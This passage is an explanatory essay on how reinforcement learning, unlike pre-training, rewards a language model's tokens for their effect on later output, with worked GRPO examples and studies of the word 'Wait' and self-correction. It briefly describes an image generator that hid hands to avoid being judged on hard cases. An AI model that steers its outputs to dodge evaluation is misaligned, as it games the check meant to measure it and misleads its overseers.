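Janus argued more specifically that the network has no stake in the consequences of its output because pre-training never samples that output. Suppose a text could continue with "aaaa", which is easy to predict, or with a page of tax law, which is hard. An agent that cared about predicting well would steer towards "aaaa". But if the training text continues with the tax law, teacher forcing supplies it as the next context whatever the network predicted. Giving "a" a higher probability raises the loss on the current token without lowering later losses, so pre-training never rewards steering.

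A language model in pre-training has no control over what it is tested on. Janus contrasts this with an image generator that learns from a second network's attempts to tell its pictures from real ones. One such generator, which drew anime characters, always posed them with their hands out of sight. Hands are notoriously hard for these systems to draw, and the generator could avoid showing them because it controlled which pictures the second network examined.

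The argument applies to the network's output but not to everything inside it. Losses at later positions adjust the computations at earlier positions, because later positions use those computations through attention. This is how a network can learn to plan a rhyme within a pass. But no adjustment depends on what would have happened if the loop had sampled a different word.

### Rewarding a whole rollout

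Reinforcement learning changes this. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights and $\pi_\theta$ its probabilities. Pre-training minimises the loss on a fixed collection $D$ of existing text:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big].$$

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward $R$ of the model's own rollouts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\big].$$

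The important difference is that changing the weights changes which rollouts $y$ the loop produces but does not change the text in the collection $D$. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that, for the mathematics and programming problems used to train DeepSeek's reasoning models, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

To raise $J$, the training program follows its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the expected reward fastest:

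$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[(R(y) - b)\sum_t \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

The sum is the same adjustment that pre-training would make if $y$ were a training text. The factor in front makes every token in the rollout more probable if the reward is above the baseline $b$, and less probable if it is below. GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, samples a group of rollouts for each problem and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It also usually divides by the spread of the group's rewards.

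Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has just written a doubtful line of algebra. It continues with "Wait" 2 per cent of the time and with "So" 98 per cent of the time. After "Wait", the later passes tend to recheck the line, and 60 per cent of rollouts end with the right answer, compared with 30 per cent after "So". In 1,000 rollouts, 306 answers are right, so the baseline is 0.306. A right answer then counts as $+0.694$ and a wrong one as $-0.306$.

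| Next word | Rollouts | Right | Wrong | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 20 | 12 | 8 | +5.88 |
| So | 980 | 294 | 686 | −5.88 |

The program makes "Wait" more probable and "So" less probable, although most of the right answers came after "So". The reward doesn't depend on the word itself. Eight of the 20 rollouts with "Wait" failed, and the program lowered the probability of "Wait" in response to those. The word becomes more probable overall only because the text that follows it reaches the right answer more often.

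Next-token training would treat the same word differently. If people write "Wait" at 2 per cent of such points, the loss on this token is lowest, at about 0.098, when the network gives "Wait" a probability of 2 per cent. Raising that probability to 50 per cent would increase the loss to 0.69, but it would also raise the expected reward from 0.306 to 0.45.

### What is left of janus's argument

"Wait" contributes to the answer, and so to the reward, only when later passes read it and do something different as a result. Reinforcement learning therefore favours tokens for their effect on the model's own future input. janus assumed that training never does this, so the argument cannot show that a network trained this way has no stake in consequences.

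Rewarding a network for correct answers doesn't show that it wants them. Training on rewards makes some behaviour more probable, and a network could score well through thousands of separate habits, such as rechecking after a doubtful line, without representing the reward or anything like a desire for it. Inferring the desire from the reward would again be the fallacy of division, because it attributes the purpose of the whole training process to the network, which is only one part of that process.

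The argument still holds for a base model trained only on text from other sources. Janus's essay was about such models and left open how reinforcement learning would change them.

In practice the boundary is blurred. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts with thousands of example conversations, applies reinforcement learning, and then uses rejection sampling, in which the model generates candidate answers and the program keeps the best (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). The network then learns from the chosen answers by ordinary next-token prediction. The loss has the same form as in pre-training, but the training text now depends on which of the model's own answers succeeded.

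A base model can also pick up behaviour that reinforcement learning produced in another model. Developers now include written-out reasoning in the later stages of pre-training, and much of it comes from models trained with reinforcement learning. The base model may then imitate text that earned a reward, even though its own rollouts were never rewarded.

### Where does "wait" come from?

Much of the interest in this word comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding only accuracy and format. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when the most common of several answers was used. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider what it had already written. *DeepSeek-R1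 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark this behaviour.

The worked example suggests how this could happen, but it assumes that the model already writes "Wait" at 2 per cent of such points. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the loop samples. If the starting probability were one in a million, the word would appear at this point in about one of every 62,500 groups of 16 rollouts.

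In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. They examined 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" stayed below one occurrence in 20,000 tokens. The table shows some of their results.

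| Model and stage of training | MATH-500 before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, reinforcement | 11% → 91% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner 4B, reinforcement (the exception) | 71% → 79% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B, late pre-training | 0.1% → 36% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement | 52% → 85% | 5.1 → 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, taught the word, then reinforcement | 41% → 78% | 7.5 → 0 |

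The first figure for Open-Reasoner-Zero overstates the gain because the base model does badly with that prompt format. Still, the trained model solved over 90% of the problems and wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Other phrases for reconsidering, such as "hold on", did not replace it. Evidently, a model can learn a lot from rewards without learning to interrupt itself in words.

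In OLMo-3, the word appeared during a late stage of pre-training that included written-out reasoning, and reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency. This fits the worked example, in which the word has to be present before rewards can make it more common. But the increase depended on the training recipe. When Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO from the same base model for 400 steps, the word became slightly less common.

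The last row of the table is the most useful check on the worked example. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", then applied reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, the word no longer appeared in a sample of three million tokens. It also disappeared when longer answers were allowed, so the length limit does not fully explain the result. One explanation is that the fine-tuned model had learned to write "Wait" without doing anything useful after it. In the worked example, training does not favor "Wait" if answers after it are right only as often as answers after "So", and removes it if they are right less often.

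### Does training improve self-correction?

Kou and colleagues tested whether OLMo-3 uses the word "wait" at the right time, which counting the word can't show. They gave the model the beginning of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it appeared after 47 per cent of the openings with an error and 20 per cent of those without. Afterwards the figures were 74 and 25 per cent.

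Psychologists summarise such results with a measure called $d'$:

$$d' = z(\text{rate after errors}) - z(\text{rate without errors}),$$

where $z$ turns a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A value of zero would mean that the word appears equally often with and without an error. Here $d'$ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the word became a better signal of errors. It also became a more frequent false alarm. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) complains of the same thing in other models trained by reinforcement, which check their work when there is no need.

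The test covers only arithmetic errors in one series of models, and it records whether a word appears, not whether the model fixes the error. A small blind review comes closer to measuring correction. Experts read 60 sentences from before and after OLMo-3's reinforcement training, and their judgements imply that the share of sentences revising an earlier step rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent. One language model's judgements of the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, which is a reason to distrust automatic counts of "reflection". Sinha and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 thinking models resisted planted errors is also consistent with better correction, although it has other possible explanations.

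### A few hundred decisions

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked how many of a trained model's choices account for its advantage over the base model. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, training raised the share of correct answers from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent.

They then ran both networks on the same growing text. The loop sampled from the base model when the two agreed on the most probable next token, and otherwise took the trained model's most probable token. The networks disagreed at about 4 per cent of tokens. The mixture solved 18.4 per cent of the problems, recovering about nine tenths of the gain.

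The combined system's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the trained model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's. Four per cent of those tokens, about 250 per answer, came from the trained model, and each became part of the context for everything after it. In one successful answer, the base model gave 809 as a total, the trained model supplied the word "Wait", and the base model then checked whether it had counted anything twice.

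| What the loop wrote | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to open with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, base model's own first choice at the disagreements | 14.7% |
| Trained model's first choice at the disagreements | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The trained model nearly always opens with "Alright", and that word alone recovered about a third of the gain. Most of the rest depended on later choices. The most visible of these was "Wait", but accuracy fell by more than half when a rule inserted it wherever the base model began a new heading after a formula. "Wait" and similar words were a tiny part of what the trained model contributed. In the successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed, three quarters of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were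 ordinary changes of wording.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning taught the model when to take certain steps more than how to carry them out, since the base model carried them out well enough once it had the first word. Tests with 256 attempts per problem also support this. The base model solved 61.6 per cent of the problems at least once, the trained model 61.4 per cent, and the mixture 67.5 per cent. The trained model's choices therefore helped the mixture solve problems that the trained model did not solve by itself.

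This result bears more on agency than the frequency of any word does. The trained model's choices make up little of the text but redirect the whole rollout, and the failure of the fixed rule shows that their value depends on the situation. Changing course when the situation calls for it is part of what people mean by pursuing a goal. The evidence comes only from mathematics and mostly from one small model, and the experiment had to run the trained model at every token to find the 4 per cent that mattered.

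### The loop, the tools and the training

A system may behave like an agent because of the loop, the tools and memory around it, or training on outcomes. The loop lets an intermediate result affect the next step. Tools let the text affect something outside itself and return results that the network did not predict, such as a failed test. Memory can keep a goal available after the original instruction has left the context. Training on outcomes makes the system more likely to use the loop, tools and memory to achieve a goal.

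Even a base model can be run in a loop with tools. Given a working search engine and the opening of a detective story, it could look up real addresses for as long as doing so fit the story. But a story in which the detective gives up would be just as good a continuation. A model trained with rewards only for solved cases is more likely to keep searching.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses a stricter standard that requires a system to have its own goals. It quotes a reply conceding that present models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. A timer could restart the loop every morning with no change to the network, so the lack of initiative largely reflects how companies deploy these systems. But a timer would not supply a goal, which would still have to come from the prompt, the character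 or training.

The three sources also interact, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Here are invented success rates on a long task, with the loop running in every case.

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 5% |
| Trained on outcomes | 10% | 50% |

Tools add 3 percentage points to the base model's score and 40 to the trained model's. Training adds 8 points without tools and 45 with them. There is no single correct way to divide the final 50 per cent between tools and training. Without the loop, all four scores would presumably be close to zero.

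METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes estimates of their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tested systems combine the loop, tools and training on outcomes, so their horizons correspond to the bottom right of the table. A longer horizon is evidence that the combined system can keep working towards a result for longer, but it can't show which part improved or whether a single pass has goals.
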